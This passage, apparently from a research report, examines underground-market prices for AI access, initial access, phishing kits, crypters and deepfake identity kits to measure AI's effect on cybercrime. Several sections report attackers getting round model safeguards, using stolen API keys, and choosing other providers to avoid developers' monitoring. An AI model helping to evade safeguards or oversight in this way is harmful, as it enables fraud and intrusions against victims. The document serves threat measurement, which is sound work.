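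The premium rises by half, correctly indicating that safeguards have become a bigger obstacle. A premium measured against the official price would be negative in both months, as though safeguards made misuse cheaper, and would fall further as the safeguards improved. The price of prohibited access alone would also mislead, because it falls by a quarter.

Prohibited use can carry a premium even though sellers may not advertise it as a separate product. Suppose every resold account costs $20. An ordinary customer keeps one for a month, while a customer who makes prohibited requests gets banned every ten days and needs three. Prohibited use then costs $60 a month, a premium of $40. This is the same correction as the price per working account, except that the life of the account depends on what the customer does with it. To measure how long accounts last under prohibited use, researchers would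 need ban records from the developers, since they could hardly misuse stolen accounts themselves.

Replacement guarantees might offer another estimate. If a seller charges $20 for an account without a guarantee and $35 for one with it, customers who choose the guarantee value it at $15 or more. But only part of that $15 would be due to safeguards, because an account can also stop working when its owner notices the bill and changes the password, which would affect an ordinary customer just as much.

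A premium of zero could mean that the safeguards are useless, or that customers are spending their own time getting around them, which the price doesn't include. Very strong safeguards might leave no price to compare, as phone checks nearly did for Gmail accounts. The premium also depends on the alternatives. If an open-weight model becomes good enough for the job, criminals will pay less for prohibited access to a frontier model, and the premium will shrink even if the safeguards haven't weakened.

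### The price of a prohibited picture

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of a finished product that safeguards are supposed to prevent. They found people selling AI-generated nude images of real women, made without their consent. Buyers would have little reason to pay for such images if any untrained user could make them with a mainstream model. The researchers therefore see the trade as a sign that safeguards were having some effect, and propose that changes in its prices could show how well some safeguards work over time.

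The one price list they publish dates from the second quarter of 2023. The seller asked $1 for one picture, $8 for ten, $40 for fifty and $75 for ninety. Each picture cost 80 cents in the packages of ten and fifty but 83 cents in the package of ninety, which suggests that the seller hadn't thought hard about the prices. The list is a starting point for a price series, but it comes from a single seller, and there is no record of what customers paid.

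Pictures would be easier to track than malware in some respects, because pictures are much alike and customers can see what they have received. But the price also has to cover the seller's work, equipment and risk of prosecution. If the same seller charged 10 cents for a permitted picture and 80 cents for a prohibited one of equal quality, the 70-cent difference would include compensation for the legal risk as well as the cost of getting around safeguards.

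The idea could have been tested in early 2026, when Grok, the model built into the social network X, was producing sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. If the price depended mainly on safeguards, it should have fallen sharply. Hughes and colleagues give no prices from that period, so their data can't show whether it did.

Even a complete price series would not measure any particular developer's safeguards, because the price would mostly reflect the easiest way to make the pictures. People can adapt open-weight image models on ordinary home computers, and as this gets easier, prices should fall whatever the large developers do. Researchers also couldn't make test purchases without commissioning more abuse.

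### Running an open-weight model instead

Criminals who don't want to depend on stolen accounts can run an open-weight model. They then have to pay for hardware and spend time setting it up, and the model may be less capable. The fairest comparison is the cost of each task that succeeds:

cost per success = (access or hardware + labour) / number of successes

In this invented example, a resold frontier subscription costs $50 and allows 100 attempts a month. A rented server costs $300 and can handle up to 2,000 attempts with an open-weight model. The frontier model takes two hours of labour a month and the open-weight model takes ten, with labour valued at $20 an hour. The frontier model is more capable but refuses some requests.

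| | Resold frontier model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access or hardware | $50 per 100 attempts | $300 for up to 2,000 attempts |
| Labour | $40 | $200 |
| Attempts that succeed | 60% | 50% |
| Cost per success with 100 attempts | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| Cost per success with 2,000 attempts | $0.87 | $0.50 |

The resold frontier model is much cheaper for the small user, but a server is cheaper for the large user. If stronger safeguards halved the frontier model's success rate to 30 per cent, the small user would pay $3 per success and still have no reason to switch. Safeguards that raise costs may therefore do more to discourage small users than to stop large ones, who have a cheaper alternative. This comparison doesn't apply to tasks that the open-weight model can't do at all. For those, a criminal has to find a way to use the frontier model or do without AI.

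The labour could easily cost more than in the example. Sophos found that forum members needed help with basic setup even for the AI tools and keys sold there. Hughes and colleagues report that forum members found open-weight models slower, much less useful and demanding to run, though this mostly predates the stronger open-weight models of 2026. Few criminals could avoid the problem by building their own model. In a discussion described by the security company ReliaQuest, forum members said this would take far more money than most of them have.

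More recent evidence suggests open-weight models are becoming more attractive. Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, and Pogorelec reports that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, with skilled members moving towards them. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) also found forum members comparing commercial models with ones they could run themselves, but describes these debates as typical of less skilled users. Mentions don't show how many people switched or what it cost them.

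Some attackers also avoid paying for hardware. Hultquist said that criminal and state-backed groups were breaking into companies' cloud servers and running their own models there. In the example, a free server would reduce the cost per success to $4 for the small user and 20 cents for the large one. Resold access to an open-weight model, like the GLM offer Bitsight reported, would also save most of the setup work. Official prices and server rents could therefore both be far above what criminals pay.

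### Attacks charged to someone else

Bitsight found one tool, offered for sale on a restricted forum, that connects the trade in stolen keys directly to attacks. The tool uses AI to look for weaknesses in other people's systems with little human involvement. Customers supply their own model access with stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the keys' owners pay for the computing. According to Pogorelec, the tool also sidesteps the models' safety training, which a stolen key would not do by itself.

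The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, and a finding may be a trivial flaw or a false alarm. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if few of its findings were accurate. If 2 per cent were real and serious, for example, an attacker would have about 21 weaknesses to exploit. The advertisement is good evidence that somebody expected criminals to use stolen computing for attacks, but not that any attack succeeded.

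The tool's price would be a poor measure of what these attacks cost, because it leaves out the computing. AI may be a small expense in a fraud that also needs bank accounts and staff, but it could be most of the cost of an automated scan. If AI made up 80 per cent of a scan's cost at official prices, a 97 per cent discount on it would cut the total by 78 per cent, and free keys would cut it by 80 per cent. Attackers can use stolen keys to run such tools, so the price of keys should rise if the tools become popular, unless thieves can easily steal more. Bitsight expects sellers to start offering keys specifically for these tools. If they do, researchers could compare their price with that of keys for ordinary use.

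However, attackers who steal keys for their own use don't have to buy them. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a ten-day operation in which the victims paid for most of the attack. If the attackers took their access directly from those victims, the campaign would not have shown up in resale prices, however much AI had helped.

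## Prices of established attack services since 2023

Criminals were buying network access, phishing kits and malware long before they had chatbots, so researchers can in principle compare current prices with earlier ones. If AI has made attacks cheaper, the prices of these services should have fallen since 2023. The most widely quoted evidence is a 69 per cent drop in the price of initial access. Ordinary access probably has become cheaper, but the drop is a poor measure of AI's contribution.

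### A three-year fall in the price of access

Flashpoint (Millares, 2026) reports that the average price of initial access fell from $1,427 to $439, and that ransomware victims rose by 45 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It says AI "has driven" the price down, and credits agents that automate break-ins, which it saw criminals release in the first half of 2026.

The same two prices, $1,427 and $439, had already appeared in February 2026. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, gives them as the averages for the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. It credits them to the security firm Darkweb IQ, as does The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Invezz's *ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small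 businesses* (2026) repeated them on 27 February, four months before Flashpoint's half-year ended.

The two firms report the same pair of averages, down to the dollar, so the figures almost certainly come from one measurement. The price fell over three years, by an average of about 32 per cent a year. Flashpoint does not date the starting price, so a reader could easily assume that the fall took six months.

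Most of the fall also seems to have come before 2026. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, cites a Chainalysis average of about $671 for 2025. If that figure belongs to the same series, $756 of the $988 fall had already happened by then. Agents released in 2026 can't explain that earlier drop, although earlier AI tools might explain some of it.

The rise in victims is uncertain too. Flashpoint counts 6,256 victims in one place and 5,410 in another, and gives the same 45 per cent increase for both. Such counts rely on the websites where ransomware groups name their victims, and Chainalysis warns that some groups repost old victims or claim other groups' victims. Groups name victims partly to make them pay, so the lists could also grow if fewer victims pay promptly.

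### Why Rapid7's average went the other way

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price for initial access of $113,275 in the second half of 2025, compared with Rapid7's average of $2,726 a year earlier. On these figures, access became about 42 times as expensive while Darkweb IQ's average was falling.

| Source | Period | Where | Average | Typical price |
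|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | July 2020 to June 2021 | Numerous dark-web sites | $5,400 | Median $1,000 |
| Cyberint | 2023 | RAMP, BreachForums, XSS, Exploit | $1,979 | Mostly $500 to $3,000 |
| Cyberint | 2024 | The same four | About $1,295 | Mostly $500 to $3,000 |
| Rapid7 | July to December 2024 | Exploit, XSS, BreachForums | $2,726 | Nearly 40% at $500 to $1,000 |
| Rapid7 | July to December 2025 | The same three, plus DarkForums and RAMP | $113,275 | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
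| Darkweb IQ | January to March 2023 | Not named | $1,427 | Not given |
| Darkweb IQ | January to March 2026 | Not named | $439 | Not given |

The 2020–21 row comes from KELA, an Israeli security company. Cyberint's figures come mostly from its *Initial Access Brokers Report* (2025). DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* supplies Cyberint's 2024 average and the typical price for late 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* gives the dates and forums that Rapid7's first report covers.

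Between the two reports, Rapid7 added two forums to its sample, DarkForums and RAMP, which supplied 429 of the 530 sale threads (81 per cent) in the second. Rapid7 says that DarkForums had by far the highest prices. RAMP averaged almost $6,400, so if each thread counts once, DarkForums must have averaged roughly $260,000 to produce the overall figure. That is surprisingly high for a forum that Rapid7 describes as fairly open to newcomers and full of low- to mid-tier offers. Some of the prices may be bluffs, mistakes or placeholders.

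A handful of listings could raise the average this much. If 527 threads had listed the previous year's price of $2,726 and three had listed $19.5 million each, the average would have been about $113,000, but the median would hardly have changed. DarkOwl also attributes the increase to a small number of very large listings and concludes that the typical sale stayed cheap.

Prices moved in opposite directions on the forums that Rapid7 analysed in both years. Asking prices on Exploit rose sixfold, even though the victims' average revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million. Prices on BreachForums halved, although the victims' average revenue rose slightly. With only 53 threads on Exploit and 30 on BreachForums, a few sellers could account for either change. On RAMP, two users posted 79 per cent of the threads. XSS went from almost 200 threads to 18, too few for Rapid7 to analyse.

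Average access prices were just as unstable before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. KELA's average was $6,684 in the last quarter of 2020, according to *Initial Access Remains a Booming Business on the Dark Web* (Toulas, 2021). *Access to hacked corporate networks still strong but sales fall* (Vumetric, 2022) reports averages of $3,000 in the first quarter of 2022 and $1,500 in the second, and attributes much of the change to new tactics among ransomware groups. The average rose to $2,800 in the third quarter, with a median of $1,350, according to *Initial access brokerage becoming increasingly lucrative* (SC Media).

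Total asking prices changed even more than those averages. KELA's *Q2 Ransomware Network Access Sales report* (2022) puts the total at about $660,000, for around 184 listings a month, or roughly 550 over the quarter. SC Media gives $4 million for the next quarter, from 576 listings. But 576 listings at the reported average of $2,800 come to only $1.6 million, so that average probably leaves out one or more very large listings. Including them would raise it to about $6,900.

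The Flashpoint and Rapid7 figures can both be correct. They cover different periods and probably different sellers, and a few extreme prices heavily skew one of them. Darkweb IQ may also see a part of the trade that Rapid7 doesn't, since the monthly counts it gave Chainalysis cover access that brokers offered privately. The best evidence for a real decline comes from Cyberint, which kept to the same four forums and found that the average price fell by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

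### Five other explanations for cheaper access

Darkweb IQ names AI-assisted tools as only one of three causes of an oversupply of cheap access of limited use. The other two are industrialised methods of obtaining access and the spread of infostealer logs, which are bundles of passwords and login sessions that malware has copied from infected computers.

AI-assisted intrusion is a reasonable explanation for part of the fall, because tools for it exist. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes one on DarkForums that supposedly turns a target's name into a complete attack plan, though Trellix could not tell whether it worked consistently. But the timing does not fit Flashpoint's version well. Darkweb IQ counted 675 private offers in January 2026, only 4 per cent more than a year earlier and 40 per cent fewer than at the peak in June 2025. If agents flooded the market in 2026, they did so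 after January, which left only February and March for them to bring the first-quarter average down to $439.

Stolen credentials explain the pattern at least as well. Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected machines in the first half of 2026, which yielded about 1.7 billion stolen credentials and similar data. Such logins have been cheap for years. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found that 91 per cent of prices on Genesis Market, which sold access to infostealer victims' accounts, were between $1 and $20, with a median of $5. A broker who finds a company login in a cheap batch can sell it for a few hundred dollars without breaking into anything.

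Darkweb IQ adds that access with control over a whole network still sells for more. This fits the credentials explanation, because a stolen password usually belongs to an ordinary employee. If AI agents could carry out whole intrusions, network-wide access should have become cheap as well. But agents that could only manage the first step would produce the same price pattern as stolen passwords, and criminals may use AI to search the logs for valuable logins. The two causes are therefore hard to separate.

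Brokers have also moved towards smaller victims, whose networks are worth less. In Cyberint's data, the share of listings for companies with revenue of $5 million to $50 million grew from 53 per cent in 2023 to 60.5 per cent in 2024. This shift must have had a limited effect on the average price. Even if access to these companies had been free in both years and the average price of the rest had stayed the same, the overall average would have fallen by only 16 per cent, less than half of the fall that Cyberint recorded.

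Market closures can lower access prices while sellers rebuild their reputations, but they can also raise prices by removing sellers and making access scarcer. Police action and arrests drove brokers off BreachForums, and many left XSS for newer forums. Prices moved in opposite directions on Exploit and BreachForums, which suggests that no single effect dominated.

A change in sampling could explain some or all of the fall, because Chainalysis doesn't say which forums or private channels Darkweb IQ watched in 2023 and 2026. If Darkweb IQ gained access to more channels that sell cheap logins in bulk, its average price would have dropped even if no seller changed their prices.

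Access may also have become less valuable to buyers. Chainalysis estimates that total ransomware payments fell by about 8 per cent in 2025 while the number of claimed victims rose by 50 per cent, so payments per claimed victim fell by about 39 per cent. A ransomware group that expects to earn less from each network will offer less for access to it, whatever the broker's costs.

Sales volumes would normally help show whether prices fell because of lower costs or weaker demand. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to brokers in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Because the average price fell, similar revenue implies more sales, which favours supply-based explanations. But at $671 each, $14 million would pay for almost 21,000 sales, and Darkweb IQ counted only 8,873 private offers that year. Expensive sales, public listings and brokers buying from one another could explain the difference.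 The volume evidence is only suggestive because no one has published actual sales.

Brokers usually state the victim's country, industry and revenue, and the level of access. A hedonic regression on those features, using the same forums throughout, would show whether access to similar companies had become cheaper. This would be better evidence because it would control for smaller victims and a changing mix of forums, though not for the effect of stolen credentials on prices.

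### Phishing kits

A phishing kit contains the fake login pages and other material that a fraudster needs to collect passwords. *Weaponized AI*, by the cybersecurity company Group-IB, describes a Spanish-speaking group that sold kits for $150 to $900. For $500 a month, customers got the kits and Android malware that intercepted the codes banks send by text message. Group-IB first noticed the group in early 2023, and Spanish police broke it up in October 2025. AI-assisted tools for sending malicious email cost $50 to $1,000.

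AI could replace much of the work of copying a bank's website, translating it and writing the phishing messages. It helps less with the other things a customer pays for, such as web hosting and a way past the bank's security codes. If the price of the whole package had fallen from $500 to $400, for instance, the cause might be a large saving on copying, translation and writing, or a small saving on every part.

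The $150 to $900 range covers one seller's kits over almost three years, and those kits imitated more than 36 institutions, so it can't show a trend. To measure one, a researcher would need archived listings from before 2023 for kits that imitated a similar number of banks and came with the same support. Forum archives probably contain such listings, but someone would have to extract and match them.

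### Malware and the tools that hide it

There are more old prices for malware, but they cover a mix of products. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) examined prices in CrimeBB, a research archive of forum posts. More than 80 per cent of the prices mentioned for hacking tools were under $1,000, about a fifth were close to $100, and none exceeded $8,000. For 2026, SOCRadar, another security company, gives a starting price of $15 for ordinary password-stealing malware, while Group-IB gives a range of $100 to $200 for stealers advertised as AI-enhanced. Neither the starting price nor the range is comparable with the older figures.

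AI can write and modify malware, so it could plausibly lower production costs in this market. But source code for many kinds of malware was already free or cheap, which leaves less to save. Following a few products with similar features over several years would be more informative than comparing categories.

Crypters, tools that hide malware from antivirus software, have a more promising price record. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) draws on 491 threads about them from one large Russian-language forum, dated January 2020 to August 2025. Hiding one file through an automated service cost $7 to $250, though one low-cost service charged $5. Subscriptions cost $20 to $3,000 a month. Source code or a complete business sold for $1,500 to $20,000, and some groups offered developers a salary of $5,000 to $15,000 a month to work only for them.

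These ranges cover the whole period. Sorting the threads by year would give almost three years of prices on either side of ChatGPT's release. The data would still be sparse, with about seven threads a month split between several kinds of service. Jeannot and colleagues report that experienced members thought most crypter sellers were cheats or did poor work, so a low price may only mean that the product is worthless.

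Crypter customers mainly pay for upkeep, because antivirus companies learn to recognise each version and sellers may have to replace it every day or two. If a $20 file stays undetected for four days, the customer pays $5 a day. If better detection cuts that to one day, the quality-adjusted price rises to $20 a day, although the advertised price is still $20. AI could make crypters cheaper to maintain, but defenders use AI too, so it could also shorten the time each version stays undetected.

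In 2026, Trellix found a seller on the same forum who claimed to use AI to make every copy of a crypter different. Trellix notes that the idea is old and that AI's contribution is to automate the variation. During five weeks of observation, the sales thread included updates, a customer review and a dispute over support, which is good evidence of a working business. The thread doesn't show whether the seller's costs had fallen, and a seller with a better product might charge more.

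### Cloned voices and false identities

Voice cloning has almost no earlier prices for comparison. Group-IB reports that ready-made cloning services cost less than $10 a month, while platforms for running fraudulent calls cost $1,000 to $3,000. The platforms also include phone connections, scripts and software for managing staff. Cloning appears to account for little of their price, so even free cloning would not make them much cheaper.

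The older alternative was to pay people to make the calls, and a fair comparison would use the cost of a successful call. If a caller earns $10 an hour and takes five hours to deceive one person, each success costs $50. If software costs $2 an hour but takes 40 hours of calls to deceive someone, each success costs $80, and the human caller is still cheaper. In June 2025, Group-IB uncovered a call centre that combined the two, using software to transcribe conversations as they happened and suggest replies to the human operators. Used this way, AI raises the amount each worker can bring in, but the gain may go to the workers or their employer without affecting any advertised price.

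Criminals also sell material for passing the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers. Group-IB lists sets of false photographs and documents at $5 to $15, made-to-order fake pictures or videos at $10 to $50, and software that changes a person's face during a live video call at $1,000 to $10,000. All three rely mainly on AI, though forged documents and stolen photographs were available before AI was used this way.

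Group-IB has a short data series on the number of sellers, based on a count of the usernames behind posts that mentioned both deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) and identity checks.

| Year | Usernames |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 |
| 2023 | 15 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025, to September | 53 |
| 2025, Group-IB's estimate for the full year | 76 |

The rise from 15 to 50 is large enough to suggest real growth. Group-IB's 52 per cent increase for 2025 comes from scaling up a part-year count in proportion to the full year, which probably overstates the growth, because a seller who posts again in the autumn doesn't add a new username. The search would also have missed people who got customers through identity checks without deepfakes, so some of the apparent newcomers may be older sellers who started using the word.

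A better price to follow would be that of a bank or exchange account that has already passed its identity check. Criminals sold such accounts before deepfakes were practical, and buyers care more about whether the account works than how the seller got it. If AI had made the checks easy to pass, these accounts should have become cheaper, unless the checks also became stricter.

Defences can change quickly. At one financial institution, Group-IB detected 64 new devices used for deepfake fraud in November 2024 and two in December, after it introduced new detection at the end of November. Fraudsters may have moved to other banks, and Group-IB sells the detection system. Even so, the asking price of an identity kit could stay at $5 while checks like these made most kits useless, as happened with Twitter accounts after the mass suspension.

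### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

The clearest case of AI helping a seller comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its August 2025 threat intelligence report described someone who used Claude to build ransomware and sold it in packages priced at $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have produced working ransomware without Claude.

This is strong evidence of uplift for one seller, who apparently would have had nothing to sell without the model. It is not evidence that ransomware became cheaper, since the seller could have charged the going rate and kept the saving. The customers gained only if the packages were cheaper or better than what they could already buy. Anthropic's case shows that the product was on offer, but not that buyers were satisfied or that anyone used it successfully in attacks.

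Comparing these packages with earlier ones requires matching their contents, because a bare program, a program with a control panel and one that also evades antivirus software are different products. The malware in the study of eight dark-web markets had a median price of $5.45 between 2011 and 2017. The $400 price of a ransomware package is about 73 times that median, but the ratio doesn't measure a price increase for the same product, because the median covers whatever cheap programs were on sale.

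Prices are also comparable only when the terms of payment match. A flat price of $1,200 equals a 20 per cent commission on a ransom of $6,000. Chainalysis puts the median ransom payment in 2025 at $59,556, on which the same commission would be about $11,900. The package is therefore much cheaper for a customer who collects a ransom of that size, but a large platform's commission also pays for its other services and a name that victims recognise. A customer who never collects a ransom owes no commission but has still paid the $1,200 for the package.

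One price list from 2025 is only a starting point. Comparing prices before and after capable models arrived would require data on several sellers from each period, with some evidence that their products worked and that people bought them. If new sellers who depended on AI charged $400 for packages that used to cost $1,000, with the same features and success rate, that would be good evidence that savings were reaching buyers.

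The last column of the table below shows how strong the evidence is that AI changed the cost or supply of each service, whether or not its price moved.

| Service | Data quality | Direction of price since 2023 | Strength of the link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Fair: several firms since 2020, but changing samples and few medians | Probably down for ordinary access, unclear for high-level access | Weak: stolen credentials and lower ransom income per victim are strong rivals |
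| Phishing kits | Poor: one seller's range | Unknown | Moderate: AI can do much of the work, but nobody has measured the saving |
| Malware | Poor: old and new prices cover different products | Unknown | Weak |
| Tools that hide malware | Fair: 491 threads from one forum, 2020 to 2025 | Unknown without yearly prices | Weak: one seller's claim to use AI |
| Voice cloning | Poor: current prices only | Unknown | Strong for the product's existence, none for a price change |
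| False identity checks | Poor for prices, fair for numbers of sellers | Unknown | Moderate to strong: sellers of deepfakes have multiplied |
| Ransomware packages | Poor: one seller's price list | Unknown | Strong for that seller, weak for the market |

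## AI use that never reaches a market

Outsiders could find the ransomware that somebody built with Claude because its developer offered it for sale. If the developer had used it only to attack companies directly, the uplift would have been just as large, but there would have been no listing, price or new seller to count. This kind of private use is the biggest gap in market data. Criminal market data also don't include what these users spend on AI, because an ordinary subscription costs the same whether the customer writes newsletters or malware, and the money goes to the AI company. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't need a subscription.

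*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, or about 47 a month. By comparison, the eight dark-web markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied received about 34 reviews a month for malware. The periods differ and an account is not a sale, but the private malware work that one AI company caught was at least comparable in scale to the well-documented retail trade on those markets.

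Nobody knows what those 560 users would have done without Claude. Some might have bought malware, in which case sellers lost customers because making it had become cheaper than buying it. Others might have copied free code, or given up. The last two groups would look the same in a malware price index, since neither would have bought anything, but the people who would have given up gained far more from Claude.

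AI use by criminal businesses that do their work in-house is just as hard to see. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned the accounts of an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. If such an operation employs its own staff, any saving from AI would appear only in its wage bill.

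### What people said on the forums

People on underground forums also discuss things they never buy or sell, and Hughes and colleagues used these discussions to look for AI adoption directly. They searched a research archive of forum posts for threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025, and took all 97,895 that contained a word from a list of AI-related words. The list included "model" and "prompt", which people also use in other senses, so the total is not a count of discussions about AI.

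They first used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. It found 122 topics, of which 11 concerned AI, and these 11 never had more than 100 threads a month. But on six boards devoted to AI, the software failed to assign 43.7 per cent of threads to any topic. It also needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it was likely to miss a new technique that only a few people had mentioned.

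The researchers drew their main conclusions from reading discussions. They analysed 3,203 threads: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The model's selection was the most detailed, but by itself it would have been very misleading because it made coding look like the main use of AI. The other samples showed that other uses were much more common.

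Members' accounts help explain why novices got so little out of AI coding tools. Users had to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes, so AI mostly saved time for people who could already program. Even they used it largely for routine code, often for lawful jobs or hobbies. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve malware. When one member explained how to hide malware with an AI model's help, another joked that it would let security analysts finish their day's work in an hour.

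AI was more useful in schemes that earn very little per victim or visitor. Members used it to fill websites with text to attract search traffic and advertising income, and to make social media bots behave more like people. Others used it in romance fraud. One described replying to messages in a cloned voice and, in a few cases, making live video calls with a fake face. AI also hurt some of these businesses. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and some fraudsters believed that potential victims were turning to chatbots for romance instead.

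The researchers extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. The extra seven months added 77,395 threads, at about four times the earlier monthly rate. The increase could reflect more discussion of AI or a change in what the archive collected. The main change they noticed was that members had widely adopted Claude for coding, as legal software companies were at the time. Most used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it.

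Members also reported falling prices for software work and a shortage of freelance jobs. Some said they had finished a program with AI but complained that they couldn't make money from it. These reports would fit a market where AI had made programming cheaper and competition had forced sellers to pass the savings on to customers. But they are complaints, not price records, and some of the work was legal freelancing, so they are better evidence of cheaper coding in general than of cheaper attacks.

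### The missing trade in tools and guides

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI had not caused any major disruption of the "hacking" side of cybercrime by mid-2026. They base this partly on what forum members sold and shared. In the past, when a tool or method worked, members soon began selling it, along with tutorials and help for beginners. The researchers found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model, and no market in AI services for running booters, managing botnets or cashing out. Members shared few prompts except those meant to get round safeguards. The researchers think real gains would have left much more evidence, because AI was such a popular subject that anyone with a reliable method could have won customers and admiration.

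The argument has some force because members of the same forums did discuss AI where it was helping. They wrote at length about using it for search spam, bots and romance fraud, including what went wrong. If AI had been equally useful for running botnets, someone would probably have written about that too.

A useful capability doesn't always create a trade. Some members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces in a more human way. Others generally told them to use a mainstream AI company's own product, which could already do much of this, so there was no opening for a criminal seller. The same applies to help with coding. This is a serious problem for the argument because the researchers found that most AI adoption involved mainstream products.

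Discussion can also decline because a method works. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then steadily became rarer. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people had found methods that worked and stopped asking. This is plausible, so the small number of discussions about AI agents does not by itself show that agents were useless. The pattern over time helps somewhat to distinguish success from failure, since article writing first went through a burst of questions and shared tips, and agents for running criminal services did not.

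Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the forums they studied are open to anyone, so they don't cover invitation-only groups or people who communicate only in private. Criminals may also have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, and those who do well have reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case that a forum study could miss. OpenAI banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to develop malware, and connected them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in those groups' Telegram channel. Hughes and colleagues reply that the forums are still large and that a major advance elsewhere would eventually have spread to them, but that could take a long time, and the models change every few months.

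In 2026, the researchers also saw more requests than before for AI-related services, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. People were requesting and advertising AI "skills" too, which can mean either personal expertise or files of instructions for an AI agent. The researchers' argument is therefore stronger for 2025 than for the months after the spring 2026 models came out.

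### Attacks that AI developers and security teams found

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a case that no price list would have revealed. Several criminals were planning to attack many organisations at once through a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check. Google reported it to the tool's maker, and this may have prevented the attack.

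Google has high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Google's own, to find and exploit the flaw. Their program had a tidy, textbook style, with long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the program, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the software's logic, which leading models are good at finding and conventional scanning tools often miss. Whether a person or a model found the flaw, the criminals meant to exploit it themselves, so a market researcher would have seen nothing.

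Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has more examples, from December 2025 to August 2026. A person Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics.

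Some of the proceeds reached a market. The person who searched the apps, for instance, also ran a shop for stolen payment cards. But buyers pay for what a card can be used to steal, so the price doesn't show how many hours of work the thief saved. The activist had a political motive and published the stolen information instead of selling it.

These cases also suggest why there was so little trade in AI attack tools. Anthropic found that several groups relied on publicly available frameworks that let AI agents carry out many stages of an attack. A similar product would be hard to sell to people who could download one for free. This would also explain how the capability could spread without forum members paying each other for it.

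Incident reports are much better at showing that something has happened than how often it happens. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. It believes that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier, but it had no similar attackers without AI to compare them with. None of the cyberattacks it describes involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so the cases don't show how much those models would help attackers. AI companies may also want to seem vigilant or make their models seem powerful, although reports of misuse can embarrass them.

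Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of their study to 56 per cent in the second. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score measures how worrying the activity was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, but these had the highest average score of any type of activity the researchers compared.

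OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence of new tactics, or that the company's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. This is partly compatible with the 2026 cases, because Anthropic also says that none of the operations it found depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers can gain a great deal of uplift without new techniques, for example by using familiar methods on ten times as many targets.

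Each AI developer sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. These attackers may therefore be missing from both the forums and the developers' records.

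### When silence in a market is informative

Silence is evidence against a capability only if somebody who had it would probably have offered it where researchers could see. That requires three things. Selling the capability has to be more profitable than keeping it, the seller has to be able to prove that it works, and researchers have to be watching the place where the offer appears. If *s*, *p* and *w* are the chances of each, given the ones before, then

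chance of seeing an offer from one group = *s* × *p* × *w*

chance of seeing no offer from *n* groups = (1 − *spw*)ⁿ

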